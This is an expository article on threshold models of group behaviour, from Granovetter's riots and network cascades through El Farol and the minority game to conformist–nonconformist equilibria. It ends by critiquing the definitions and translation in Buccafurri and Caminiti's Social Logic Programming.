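For a crowd of a hundred with thresholds drawn uniformly at random from 1 to 100, the same formulas give a 37 percent chance that the instigator acts alone and only a 1 percent chance that everyone joins. On average, about 12 people take part, including the instigator. Granovetter's crowd has the same even spread, but with exactly one person at each threshold. Random draws almost never produce that arrangement, so his full riot is much rarer than the even spread suggests.

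In a group of n people with evenly drawn thresholds, the chance that everyone joins is exactly 1/n. For everyone to join, the lowest threshold among the recruits must be 1, the second lowest at most 2, the third lowest at most 3, and so on. Fontanari (2026) points out in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* that the same condition determines whether drivers with favourite spaces on a one-way street can all park, a problem for which mathematicians already had an exact count.

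Fontanari's later paper also corrects a number in the earlier one, though the recursion is unaffected. If high thresholds are so common that each participant brings in only half a newcomer on average, the expected final size in a large crowd is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2. The earlier paper had estimated 1.20 from simulations, and Fontanari credits the correct value to a proof by R. Zeraoulia.

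### Starting with more people

Protest organisers rarely rely on one person. In a follow-up paper, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026) extend the exact solution to any number of committed starters, who take part whatever the others do. With evenly drawn thresholds, the chance that everyone joins equals the starters' share of the crowd, so ten starters in a crowd of a hundred have a 10 percent chance of bringing in everybody.

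Other distributions produce a tipping point. If a share s of a very large crowd are starters and the rest have thresholds distributed according to F, the recurrence becomes

r(t + 1) = s + (1 − s) × F(r(t)).

Participation starts at s and rises to the first point where the new curve meets the diagonal. With the symmetric thresholds from the earlier example, a small difference in the number of starters can decide the result.

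| Starters | Final participation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 11.1% (one in nine) | 25% |
| 12% | 100% |

The curve still meets the diagonal at a low level when the share is at most one in nine. With any larger share, it stays above the diagonal until everyone has joined, so final participation jumps from a quarter of the crowd to all of it.

Full participation remains a consistent outcome however few starters there are. If participation reached 100 percent with 12 percent starters and half of those starters then lost their commitment, they would still take part because they would see everyone else doing so. To reverse the change, something would have to push participation back below the unstable crossing. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

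Some distributions of thresholds produce no tipping point. Suppose higher thresholds are steadily more common than lower ones, so that F(r) = r². If a quarter of the crowd are starters, a third end up taking part. With 40 percent as starters, two thirds take part, and with half, everyone does. Participation grows faster than the number of starters but never jumps. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that if thresholds are concentrated strongly enough near 100 percent, everyone in a very large crowd takes part only if everyone is a starter.

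Near a tipping point, finite crowds with the same number of starters can have very different final turnouts. With symmetric thresholds and exactly one starter in nine, about half of very large crowds stall at around 25 percent turnout, and in the other half everyone goes. The average turnout, 62.5 percent, is typical of neither group. As the crowd grows, the range of starting shares that leave the result uncertain shrinks, but only inversely with the square root of the crowd's size.

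The even split appears only in enormous crowds. In smaller ones, fewer than half of the cascades get past the 25 percent level, because a shortage of suitable thresholds anywhere near it can stop them. The shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the crowd's size, so halving it takes a crowd 64 times as large. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, results for crowds of ten million still differed visibly from the limiting formula.

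### How a rare cascade happens

A large cascade can occur even when the recurrence predicts that a lone instigator will fail to start one, if the crowd happens to have a very favourable set of thresholds. Enough people must have low thresholds, and those thresholds must be spaced so that somebody is always ready to join next. Fontanari works out how quickly the chance of such a cascade falls as the crowd grows.

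The distribution F(r) = r² shows how much the spacing of thresholds matters. In a crowd of n people, the chance that half have thresholds of one half or less, and so would keep going if they were all taking part, falls roughly as e^(−0.144n). The chance that one instigator brings the crowd to that level falls roughly as e^(−0.297n). For large crowds, adding ten people divides the first chance by about four and the second by about twenty.

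Fontanari also finds which thresholds the recruits are most likely to have when such a cascade occurs. If higher thresholds are more common than lower ones in the population, the recruits' thresholds are spread evenly, with just enough people at each level to keep the cascade moving. An improbable riot is therefore most likely to happen through a close copy of Granovetter's ladder. If low thresholds are more common, the need for the right spacing does not reduce the cascade's probability by any further exponential factor, because a crowd with enough willing people already has plenty who will join early.

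### When people count only their neighbours

So far, everyone has watched the whole crowd. On a network, each person watches only their neighbours, the people they are linked to, and joins when a certain share of those neighbours have joined. An extra participant still never discourages anyone from joining, so there is still a smallest and a largest consistent outcome. But what happens next now depends on where in the network the participants are, as well as how many there are.

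Suppose everyone needs at least half of their neighbours to go. In an endless line, each person has two neighbours and needs one, so a single committed starter eventually brings in everybody. On an endless square grid, each person has four neighbours and needs two, so the cascade from any finite group of starters stays inside a rectangle drawn around them. Anyone outside the rectangle has at most one neighbour inside it, so nobody outside can be the first to join.

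The economist Stephen Morris showed in 2000 that each such network has a critical threshold, above which no finite group can start a cascade that reaches everyone. The critical threshold is one half for the line, one quarter for the grid, and never more than one half for any such network. This upper limit follows from the number of links between people who have joined and people who have not. If everyone needs more than half of their neighbours to join first, each newcomer removes more of these links than he creates. The number of links is finite at the start and falls with every newcomer, so the cascade must end.

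Harris and Topaz give a test for finite networks in which some people have more influence than others. It determines whether a network can withstand any group of starters up to a given size, say three. They add up the three strongest influences on each person. If every person's total is below his threshold, three or fewer starters can't recruit anyone, so no cascade begins. If someone's total reaches his threshold, the three people who influence him most can recruit him by starting together.

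Duncan Watts studied networks with random links in 2002. Suppose everyone joins when at least a fifth of their neighbours have. One neighbour is then enough to bring in anyone who has five or fewer. A small start can spread widely if each such person who joins leads, on average, to more than one other. In a large random network, this happens when people have between about 1 and 5.8 neighbours on average, a range Watts called the cascade window. With fewer links, the network splits into separate pieces, and with more, most people have too many neighbours for one to sway them.

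Wiedermann and colleagues simulated a random network of 100,000 people with an average of ten neighbours each, which puts the average above the cascade window for a threshold of one fifth. A large cascade needed about 5 percent of the population as committed starters, even though 44 percent would never join.

Wiedermann and colleagues also used the network to explain where Granovetter's thresholds might come from. Nobody can observe a threshold distribution directly, and modellers have often assumed a bell curve, which usually leads to nobody or everybody taking part. Wiedermann and colleagues divided the population into A people who certainly act, C who may act, and the rest, who never will. If R people are taking part, the next number is A + C × F(R), where F(R) is the share of the C people whose thresholds are met. The final number therefore always lies between A and A + C.

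They then give all C undecided people the same rule, which is to join when more than a given share of their neighbours have joined. People have different numbers of neighbours, and some happen to know more participants than others. If people have ten neighbours on average and join when more than half of them have, their formula gives these results.

| Share of the population taking part | Undecided people with more than half of their neighbours taking part |
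|---|---|
| 30% | 7% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 87% |

Everyone follows the same rule, so a late joiner may be no more reluctant than the others but have few neighbours who joined early. An observer who recorded only the overall level of participation when each person joined would wrongly conclude that their thresholds ranged from below 30 percent to above 70 percent.

The formula assumes participants are scattered at random among everyone's neighbours. It matches the simulations well when the cascade is just starting or about to stop. It is less accurate in the middle of a cascade when people need about half of their neighbours to take part before they join, because participants are clustered together by then. Wiedermann and colleagues derived it only for random networks, which lack the close-knit groups found in real social networks.

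Even when people's rules differ, the effect depends on how far apart the thresholds are and how many people hold each one. Zhong and Leonard (2019), in *A Continuous Threshold Model of Cascade Dynamics*, study a chain of three groups in which people's activity can rise gradually. The middle group has a threshold of one half, and the two end groups have thresholds equally far below and above it, so the average is always one half. After an innovation appears, activity jumps if the end groups are large enough and their thresholds are far enough apart. Otherwise it grows slowly.

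## What happens when people want to avoid doing what others do?

Ten residents of a building share a small sauna, and each goes if at most three others go and stays home otherwise. In every consistent outcome of this at-most rule, exactly four people go. If five went, each would see four others and leave. If only three went, everyone at home would see three people going and join them.

The same holds for any group of n people with a common limit h, as long as h is below n − 1. If m people go, each of them sees m − 1 others, so m can be at most h + 1. Each person at home sees m people going and stays home only if m is greater than h, so m must be at least h + 1.

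The rule does not determine which four of the ten people use the sauna, since all 210 possible groups of four are consistent with it. At-least rules do determine who goes for any given group size, but they can allow several sizes.

The total is still fixed when the limits differ. Suppose six people have limits of 1, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The two with the highest limits go, along with any one of the three whose limit is 2, making a total of three. Fewer people are willing to be there as attendance rises, so only one total is stable.

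If the ten residents decide one at a time, starting with an empty sauna, the first four go and the other six stay home. If they all decide at once, all ten go, find nine others there, and leave. *A model of anonymous influence with anti-conformist agents* (Grabisch, Poindron and Rusinowska, 2019) shows that a group made up only of such people ends up alternating between nobody going and everybody going if they all keep reconsidering at the same time.

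That alternation comes from the timing. In *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016) call people with at-least rules conformists and people with at-most rules nonconformists. They prove that a network entirely of one type settles with probability one if people revise their choices one at a time, or if only some of the revisions happen to coincide. The result holds for a network of any shape, even if thresholds differ from person to person.

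### Bandwagons and snobs

Economists had names for both kinds of influence long before threshold models. In a 1950 article on consumer demand, Harvey Leibenstein defined the bandwagon effect as the extent to which demand for a good rises because others are consuming it, and the snob effect as the extent to which demand falls for the same reason. An at-most rule is a yes-or-no version of the snob effect.

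Suppose a price cut would attract ten new buyers if people ignored one another. If each extra buyer attracts another half a buyer on average (a bandwagon effect), the total approaches 20. If each extra buyer instead puts off half a buyer on average (a snob effect), the total is about seven. Demand is therefore more sensitive to price when there is a bandwagon effect and less sensitive when there is a snob effect.

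If each extra buyer attracted at least one more, sales would grow without limit. *Bandwagons and Market Demand* (Gisser, McClure and colleagues, 2009) explains that Leibenstein ruled this out by pointing to scarcity. People have limited incomes, so their response to other people's buying must eventually fade. A model in which each member of a fixed crowd either joins or doesn't needs no such assumption, because a cascade has to stop once everyone has joined.

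### The El Farol bar

The residents can avoid a crowded sauna if they can see who is already there. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist Arthur (1994) imagined a case where people can't see this. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursdays. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes if he expects fewer than 60 and stays home if he expects more. They cannot consult one another and know only how many people came in past weeks.

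If each of 100 people goes when fewer than 60 others do, any group of exactly 60 is a consistent outcome. But there are more than 10²⁸ such groups, and nobody can tell which one will form. A shared forecast does not help, because everyone goes if they all expect a quiet evening and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd, so the forecast is wrong either way.

Arthur therefore gave each person several simple forecasting rules. Suppose attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. The rule "the same as last week" predicts 35, "the same as five weeks ago" predicts 76, and "last week's figure mirrored around 50" predicts 65. Each person acts on whichever of their own rules has been most accurate so far.

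In Arthur's simulations, average attendance always converged to 60, although attendance kept changing from week to week. On average, 40 percent of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60 percent predicted fewer, but which rules people used kept changing. Regular cycles disappeared because people who expected a crowd every third week stayed away those weeks.

Arthur explains the average attendance by supposing that 70 percent of the forecasts stayed above 60 for a long time. Only about 30 people would then come, so rules that predicted about 30 would prove accurate, more people would use them, and attendance would rise. He had no exact proof, and he noted that the argument fails if every available rule predicts fewer than 60, since all 100 people would then always go.

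The result also depends on how people choose among their rules. Cohen and Restrepo (2023), in *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics in the El Farol Bar*, compare several methods and find that attendance can stay permanently above or below the limit. They propose an evolutionary method that makes this less likely and reduces the fluctuations. They also find that a steady state depends on people using different rules.

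Attendance can average 60 without any forecasting. If each person ignored the past and had a 60 percent chance of going, attendance would average 60 and typically differ from it by about five. A better test of forecasting is whether it makes the fluctuations smaller than that.

### The minority game

The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified Arthur's problem into the minority game. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the smaller side win. With 101 players, at most 50 can win a round. If they all choose by coin toss, the smaller side has 46 or 47 players on average, three or four fewer than the maximum. *Minority Games* (2008) measures efficiency by volatility, the variance of attendance over time, with higher volatility meaning lower efficiency.

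Players in the standard game choose among fixed rules that respond to the last few results. According to *Physicists attempt to scale the ivory towers of finance* (1999), attendance never settles, and the size of its irregular swings depends on how many past rounds the players remember. When memories are short, many players have similar rules and change sides together, so the swings are larger than if they chose by tossing coins. With intermediate memories, the swings are smaller than with coin tosses, so the players share the wins better than they would by chance, although each is only trying to win. With very long memories, they do about as well as with coin tosses.

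*Shedding light on El Farol* shows that the known results for the minority game carry over to a bar with 100 customers and 60 seats.

### Company, but not a crowd

A person who wants company but not a crowd has a window [l, h], so he goes when at least l and at most h others go. Suppose ten people all have the window [2, 5]. Because of the lower limit, it is possible that nobody goes, since nobody wants to be first. If anybody goes, the upper limit fixes the number at exactly six, for the same reason that exactly four use the sauna.

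In general, when everyone has the same window, with l at least 1 and h below n − 1, either nobody goes or h + 1 people do. In the example, two people have to turn up and wait for attendance to get from zero to six. A third will then join them, and people will keep arriving until there are six. If the first two leave before the third arrives, nobody ends up going.

### When no outcome is consistent

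A group whose members all share the same at-least rule, at-most rule or window always has a consistent outcome, but two people with different rules may have none. For example, if A goes to a party exactly when B goes, and B goes exactly when A does not, no outcome is consistent with both rules.

| Who goes | Who wants to change |
|---|---|
| Nobody | B, who could have the party without A |
| Only B | A, who wants to join B |
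| Both | B, who wants to avoid A |
| Only A | A, who has no reason to be there without B |

Game theorists call this situation matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the basic example of a mixed group without an equilibrium.

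John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players may choose at random. In matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time, and neither can improve his average result by changing those odds. The same is true if A and B each go half the time, though on any given night one of them will wish he had chosen differently.

The two rules alone don't determine the probabilities. Suppose A would lose three times as much by missing a party that B attends as by going to one that B skips, and B would lose three times as much by running into A as by missing a party without him. Each then goes only one time in four, although their rules haven't changed.

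The ten residents who share the sauna can also choose at random instead of coordinating. If each gains as much from a quiet sauna as he loses from a crowded one, there is an equilibrium in which each of them goes with a probability of about 39 percent. About four people go on average, but exactly four go only a quarter of the time.

Larger groups can also lack a consistent outcome. This happens, for example, if four of nine guests go when at least four others go, and the other five go unless at least four others do.

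- With three or fewer guests at the party, at least two nonconformists are at home and want to join.
- With exactly four, every conformist wants to change, because one at the party sees only three others and one at home sees four.
- With five or more, at least one nonconformist is at the party and wants to leave.

In both examples, conformists want to be where the nonconformists are, while nonconformists want to get away from them. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2025) shows that a stable outcome always exists if the influence between any two people has the same sign and strength in both directions. This condition rules out pairs in which one person wants to do what the other does and the other wants to do the opposite.

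One-way influence can cause the same problem among nonconformists alone. Suppose Ann goes exactly when Bob stays home, Bob goes exactly when Carl stays home, and Carl goes exactly when Ann stays home. If Ann goes, Bob must be at home, so Carl must be going, but Carl goes only if Ann is at home. Assuming that Ann stays home also leads to a contradiction. Any guarantee for nonconformist networks, including the one by Ramazi and colleagues, therefore requires influence to run both ways.

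### A few nonconformists in a crowd

Grabisch and Li (2019), in *Anti-conformism in the threshold model of collective behavior*, add nonconformists to Granovetter's curve. If a share x of the crowd is taking part, the participants at the next step are the conformists with thresholds at or below x and the nonconformists with thresholds above x. When everyone is a conformist, the curve never falls and must meet the diagonal, where the share taking part stays the same from one step to the next. Nonconformists can make the curve drop from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, and the crowd then has no stable level of participation.

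A single nonconformist can keep Granovetter's riot from spreading to the whole crowd. In his crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, suppose that rioters can drop out and that the person with threshold 30 now riots only while fewer than 30 people are rioting. Starting from nobody, the riot stops growing at 30 people instead of 100, because the nonconformist has dropped out and the person with threshold 31 needs one more rioter before joining.

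If the person with threshold 50 also becomes a nonconformist, participation eventually alternates between 49 and 50. Grabisch and Li prove that Granovetter's crowd has a stable outcome only when the number of nonconformists is odd. If the thresholds run from 1 to 100 instead, it has one only when that number is even.

This pattern arises because people in the model count themselves. The nonconformist with threshold 50 joins when he sees 49 rioters, then counts himself as the 50th and leaves. If everyone counted only the others, he would still see 49 and stay, and Granovetter's crowd would have a consistent outcome for any number of nonconformists. A and B would still have no consistent outcome, because the table above already counts only the other person.

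Nonconformists can also reverse the opinion of a large majority. In the model by Grabisch and colleagues, people say yes or no with probabilities that depend on how many said yes in the previous round. Suppose a tenth of a large group are nonconformists. The conformists may say yes once more than 5 percent of the group do, and certainly say yes once half do. The nonconformists may say no above the first of these levels and certainly say no from the second.

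If everyone starts with no, the nonconformists switch to yes. They make up 10 percent of the group, enough to sway some conformists, and eventually all the conformists say yes. The nonconformists then return to no, and the group stays at 90 percent yes. This reversal can happen only if people are biased, reacting differently to yes than to no. Grabisch and colleagues identify 20 possible long-run patterns, from a stable split between the two types to permanent disorder in which any set of people may say yes next.

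Large swings are less likely when people revise their choices one at a time. *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) shows that when conformists and nonconformists do this and react to the whole population, fluctuations in the share taking part shrink to zero as the population grows. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, prove that this remains true when some people copy whoever is doing best. Neither result applies to El Farol, where everyone decides at once and relies on past weeks.

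### Mixed groups on networks

On a network, each person reacts only to their neighbours. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) shows that three types are enough to describe any mixture of thresholds: people who follow the majority of their neighbours, rebels who do the opposite, and stubborn people who never change. For example, suppose someone has four neighbours and goes if at least one of them does. That person behaves like someone who has three extra neighbours who always go, and who follows the majority of all seven.

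A stable outcome exists if at least half of each conformist's neighbours are conformists too. If all the conformists make the same choice, none of them has a reason to change, whatever the rebels do. The rebels then respond only to one another and to neighbours whose choices are fixed, and such a group always has a stable outcome. Arditti and colleagues had proved a similar result for networks without stubborn people.

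However, Cao and colleagues prove that large random networks where people have few neighbours almost surely have no stable outcome. A large enough network of this kind almost certainly contains a rebel with three neighbours: one who always goes, one who never goes, and a conformist with no other neighbours. The two stubborn neighbours cancel out, so the rebel avoids whatever the conformist does while the conformist copies the rebel. As in the game of matching pennies, one of them always wants to switch, so these four people are enough to rule out a stable outcome.

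A single pair that keeps changing its decisions is enough to prevent a consistent outcome, even if everyone else in the network has settled. To find out when the changes spread, Cao and colleagues use two equations to approximate the shares of conformists and rebels who go. In these equations, the shares can keep oscillating only if there are many links between the two types. For example, with 100 links among conformists and 25 among rebels, there must be more than 100 links between conformists and rebels (twice the square root of 100 × 25).

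*Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (2026) extends the analysis to choices among more than two options. It too presents a small local arrangement that rules out a stable outcome for the whole network, and gives exact conditions for stability on simple networks such as rings, trees and stars.

For other networks, it can be difficult to tell whether a consistent outcome exists. If everyone watches the whole group, we can check each of the n + 1 possible numbers of participants. On a network, adding people step by step works for at-least rules but can fail with negative influence, because a newcomer may drive away someone we added earlier.

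Cao and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Cao and Yang that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also provide fast solutions to many other problems known to be difficult. Irfan and Ortiz therefore search for stable outcomes directly instead of following people's decisions step by step. They give fast algorithms for several special kinds of network and rules of thumb for the hard cases. One application is the US Senate, where 100 members can vote yes or no in about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to check one at a time.

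## How are such rules written in a formal language?

A computer can search for consistent outcomes once everyone's rules are written in a language with exact meanings. Buccafurri and Caminiti designed Social Logic Programming for this purpose. Each person gets a short program whose rules can refer to what other people do. Some definitions in their paper contradict its own examples, and this affects which outcomes the language allows.

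### One program per person

A logic program is a list of rules of the form "head ← body". The arrow means "if", so the head holds whenever everything in the body does, and a rule with an empty body always applies. Anything that no rule supports does not hold, so a person can refuse an action by leaving it out of his program, and "not drive" is true of anyone whose rules don't lead him to drive.

Social Logic Programming lets a rule include conditions about other people, written [condition]{property}. The square brackets contain either a range for the number of people or one person's name. The curly brackets list what those people must do or not do. Four rules are enough to express the wedding example.

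| Guest | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go ← [n/2 − 1, ]{go} | I go if at least n/2 − 1 others go |
| 2 | okay(go) ← | I may go |
| 2 | okay(drive) ← go | If I go, I may drive |
| 3 | go ← [guest 2]{go, not drive} | I go if guest 2 goes and does not drive |
| 4 | (none) | I stay home |

If the curly brackets list several things, each person counted must satisfy all of them. The condition [5, ]{own, like} needs five people who both own the phone and like it, so five owners and five other people who like it would not satisfy it. A body can contain several conditions, and "not" can stand in front of a whole condition. The shopper who avoids her friend's clothes could use the rule "buy ← like, not [friend]{buy}".

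A rule without a head is a constraint, which excludes every outcome in which its body holds. In the seating plan for the wedding, guest 1's at-most rule takes this form:

← at(T), [3, ]{at(T)}

The variable T stands for any table. The range has only a lower limit because the constraint excludes any table with three or more others.

### Tolerated actions

The rule "okay(drive) ← go" allows guest 2 to drive if he goes, but does not require him to. Buccafurri and Caminiti treat it as if it were "drive ← drive, go", which means that he drives if he goes and drives. This is deliberately circular, so that both possibilities are consistent when he goes. If we assume that he drives, the rule confirms it, and if we assume that he doesn't, nothing requires him to. The rule "drive ← go" would require him to drive if he went.

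The idea comes from an earlier language for joint decisions, proposed by Buccafurri and Gottlob in 2002. In *Implementing Joint Fixpoint Semantics on Top of DLV*, Buccafurri and Caminiti illustrate it with the example of a family choosing a car. Dad insists on anti-lock brakes and twin airbags, refuses power steering, and tolerates a large engine only if it runs on diesel. Mom wants power steering unless they buy a small city car. Their son Charlie insists on metallic paint if there is no CD player, and tolerates a CD player only with metallic paint.

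A set of features is a fixed point of someone's program if applying all the rules to it gives the same set back. The family can agree on any set that is a fixed point of all three programs, and there are eight. All eight describe a city car with metallic paint. Nobody insists on a city car, but with any other car Mom would require the power steering that Dad refuses. The sets differ only in fuel, engine size, air conditioning and the CD player. If the family wants no more features than necessary, it can choose either a basic petrol car or a basic diesel.

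This earlier language can represent what a group will do together but not which member will do what, because everyone has to accept the same list. At the wedding, guest 4's empty program accepts only an empty list, so the only outcome all the guests could accept is that nobody goes. Social Logic Programming instead labels each action with the person who does it, so guest 1 can go while guest 4 stays home.

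### Conditions inside conditions

Sometimes a person cares about a subgroup of those taking part. Buccafurri and Caminiti describe a guest who goes to a party only if at least two others go and at least one of them brings a guitar:

go ← [2, ]{go, [1, ]{guitar}}

The inner condition applies only to the people the outer condition counts. If the guest had written two separate conditions, [2, ]{go} and [1, ]{guitar}, a guitarist who stayed home could satisfy the second.

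Two other people are invited. The third guest goes unless the weather is bad. The second goes if the third does, and then brings his guitar unless the weather is bad. Neither program has a rule for deriving bad weather, so the weather is assumed not to be bad. The third guest goes, the second follows with his guitar, and the first has the company and music he wanted, so he goes too. This is the only outcome.

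The language restricts nesting in two ways. The inner range cannot have a higher upper limit than the outer one, so [3, 9] cannot appear inside [4, 7]. A condition about one named person cannot contain a condition about a group, because one person has no subgroups.

Nested conditions can describe elaborate rules. In another example, a user of a file-sharing network downloads a file if enough others share it and at least one of them has a complete copy. He tolerates sharing a file of his own if at least 33 percent of all users share it too and the sharers with fast connections make up between 20 and 70 percent of all users. The 70 percent limit is part of his attempt to avoid unbalanced network traffic.

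### From rules to outcomes

Four labelled actions are possible at the wedding: guest 1 goes, guest 2 goes, guest 2 drives, and guest 3 goes. They form 16 combinations. To test a combination, we apply all the rules to it at once and collect the results. If a rule's body holds, the results include any action the rule requires, and any action it tolerates that was already in the combination.

| Before | After applying all the rules |
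|---|---|
| Nobody goes | No change |
| Only guest 1 goes | Nobody goes |
| Only guest 2 goes, and he drives | Guests 1 and 2 go, and guest 2 drives |
| Guests 1 and 2 go, and guest 2 drives | No change |
| Guests 1, 2 and 3 go, and nobody drives | No change |
| Guests 1, 2 and 3 go, and guest 2 drives | Guests 1 and 2 go, and guest 2 drives |

A combination that does not change is a fixed point. Of the 16 combinations, only the three marked "No change" are fixed points, and they are the three outcomes that Buccafurri and Caminiti list.

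An outcome is formally called a social model, and the paper's definition requires more than a fixed point. The first step is to delete all the social conditions from everyone's program and find the sets of actions that are then fixed points for each person separately. Only combinations of these sets are candidates for social models.

This extra test removes two of the three wedding outcomes. Without its condition, guest 1's rule becomes "go ←", so he goes whatever happens, and the same is true of guest 3. Every candidate therefore includes both of them, and the candidates differ only in whether guest 2 stays home, goes without driving, or goes and drives. If guest 2 stays home or drives, guest 3's original rule keeps guest 3 at home, so the combination is not a fixed point. Only the party of three passes both tests, although the paper also presents the empty party and the party of two as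 outcomes.

Other groups have the same problem. At the picnic for six friends with thresholds 0, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, either three or six could go, but the extra test allows only six. If the friend with threshold 0 falls ill, it would be consistent for nobody to go, or for only the two friends with threshold 1 to go. But there is no social model, because the only candidate has all five remaining friends going, and the friend with threshold 5 would have only four others going.

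The seating plan also fails. Guest 1 has a rule that he sits at a table if enough people he likes are there, and a constraint that he can't share a table with three or more others. Without the social conditions, the rule puts him at every table and the constraint keeps him away from all of them, so he has no fixed point. There are therefore no candidates and no seating plan.

Marking going as tolerated for guests 1 and 3 would restore the missing candidates, but it would not help, because either guest could then stay home even when his condition is met. The wedding would have seven outcomes, including one in which guest 2 goes alone.

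### Why the extra test is there

Buccafurri and Caminiti do use the test to show that their language includes the earlier one for joint decisions as a special case. They add to every rule the condition that all the others must do the same thing, so Dad's rule "brakes ←" becomes "brakes ← [n − 1, n − 1]{brakes}".

Suppose only Dad and Mom are choosing a car. Dad insists on anti-lock brakes and Mom refuses them, so in the earlier language they cannot agree. With the new rule, Dad requires the brakes only if Mom does, so a car without them is a fixed point. The extra test correctly excludes this car, because Dad insists on the brakes once we delete his condition.

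There is a simpler way to get this result without affecting the wedding. We can leave Dad's original rule alone and add a constraint for each person and each feature, such as

← brakes, not [n − 1, n − 1]{brakes}

This excludes any outcome in which one person chooses the brakes and another does not. Everyone agrees in every remaining fixed point, so we can drop the extra test and keep all three wedding outcomes.

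### Translating the rules into one program

Buccafurri and Caminiti also show how to translate everyone's rules into a single logic program, which existing software such as DLV can solve. The translation leaves out the extra test, so the program gives all three wedding outcomes.

The translated program uses a count aggregate, an expression that returns how many items satisfy a condition. With simpler names than in the paper, guest 1's part looks like this:

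| Step | Rules |
|---|---|
| Guess whether guest 1 goes | go1 ← not stay1; stay1 ← not go1 |
| Find the others who go | yes(2) ← go2; yes(3) ← go3 |
| Count them | enough1 ← 1 ≤ #count{K : yes(K)} ≤ 3 |
| Decide whether his rule tells him to go | should1 ← enough1 |
| Reject a guess that breaks his rule | fail ← not fail, should1, not go1; fail ← not fail, go1, not should1 |

The count runs from 1 to 3 because guest 1 needs at least one of the three others to go. Guest 4 has no line in the second step because he can never go under his program.

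DLV looks for stable models. To test whether a set is a stable model, we use it to decide whether each "not" condition in the program is true or false. We delete every rule that has a false "not" condition and remove the true "not" conditions from the remaining rules. We then start with nothing and apply the simplified rules until they add nothing new. If the result is the same as the set we are testing, that set is a stable model.

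The first two rules allow either guess. If "go1" is in the set, the rule that would produce "stay1" disappears and the other rule produces "go1". If "stay1" is in the set, the reverse happens.

The last two rules work by contradiction. Suppose guest 1 should go but the guess has him staying home. If "fail" is not in the set, the first of the two rules produces it. If "fail" is in the set, that rule disappears and nothing produces it. Either way the result differs from the set we started with, so no stable model can contain this guess. The second rule excludes the opposite mistake, where he goes but shouldn't.

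The other guests' rules are translated in the same way. Guest 2's tolerated actions first become rules such as "drive ← drive, go". Guest 3's condition about guest 2 needs no counting. The four original rules become 25. The stable models contain many auxiliary items such as "enough1", and deleting these leaves the labelled actions.

### Too many people, or the wrong ones

The extra test makes the wedding a counterexample to the paper's claim that the translation always gives the same outcomes as the definitions. Where the paper's proof of this claim should deal with the test, it moves from programs without social conditions to programs with them and gives no reason why the result should carry over.

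A second difference is that an upper limit does not rule out larger numbers. By the paper's definition, [l, h]{property} is true if there is *some* group of between l and h other people who all have the property. Suppose a guest wants at most two others at his table, written [0, 2]{at this table}, and five are sitting there. The condition is still true, because any two of them form a group of two. In fact, it is always true, because a group of zero people satisfies it.

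The translation counts all five people, and five is more than two, so the condition is false. This is clearly what the language needs. In one of the paper's examples, a cupboard may share a room with at most two yellow appliances, one of which must be a fridge. The definition also allows three, because the fridge and one other appliance form a suitable group. The file-sharing user's limit of 70 percent has no effect either. The seating plan's table limit does not have this problem, because its constraint uses only a lower limit.

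The proof goes wrong here because it covers only counts that fall below the range, for which no suitable group exists. A count can also fall above the range, and then there are many suitable groups.

The translation of nested conditions is wrong, although their definition is correct. The definition applies the inner condition only to the people counted by the outer one, but the translation applies it to everybody else in the group. Suppose two guests go to the party without guitars while a guitarist stays home. The translated program counts two people going and one person with a guitar, so the first guest goes to a party without music. The paper's own party example does not reveal the mistake because its guitarist takes his guitar only if he goes.

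The mistake does show up in the file-sharing example. The user wants at least one of the people sharing a file to have a complete copy, and the program expresses this as "not incomplete". Someone who has never had the file has no incomplete copy, so the translated program counts him as having a complete one. The user may then start downloading a film that nobody on the network can supply in full.

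We can correct both problems by always counting everyone with the property, as the translation does, and repeating the outer property in the inner count. The first party guest then has two conditions:

2 ≤ #count{K : go(K)} and 1 ≤ #count{K : go(K), guitar(K)}

The second count includes only guitarists who go. For the cupboard, the first count would include all yellow appliances in the room, and the second only the yellow fridges.

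### How hard is it to find an outcome?

Buccafurri and Caminiti prove that deciding whether a group has any social model is NP-complete, even if nobody's program contains "not". This means the problem is NP-hard, like deciding whether a network has a consistent outcome, but one can quickly check a proposed solution by applying all the rules once and seeing whether anything changes.

They then consider four questions about a particular action. Two are sceptical, meaning they are about what happens in every outcome, and two are credulous, meaning they are about what happens in at least one. In the wedding example, the answers below are for the action of going, with all three outcomes allowed.

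| Question | Example in the paper | Wedding | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does everyone do it in every outcome? | Do all citizens pay their taxes? | No | coNP-complete |
| Does someone do it in every outcome? | Does someone always buy petrol when a family uses its car? | No | coNP-complete |
| Does everyone do it in some outcome? | Could European ministers vote unanimously to admit a country? | No | NP-complete |
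| Does someone do it in some outcome? | Could any of these customers buy the product? | Yes | NP-complete |

For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" answer is quick to check once someone has found a counterexample. Here, the empty party shows that it is not certain that anyone will go to the wedding. The paper's extra test excludes the empty party and leaves only the party of three, so the second answer would change to "yes".

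All four questions are at least as hard as finding out whether an outcome exists. For the sceptical questions, we can ask about an action that no program mentions, such as juggling. Nobody juggles in any outcome, so "everyone juggles in every outcome" can be true only if there are no outcomes. For the credulous questions, we can add a rule that makes everyone juggle. Somebody then juggles in some outcome if and only if an outcome exists.

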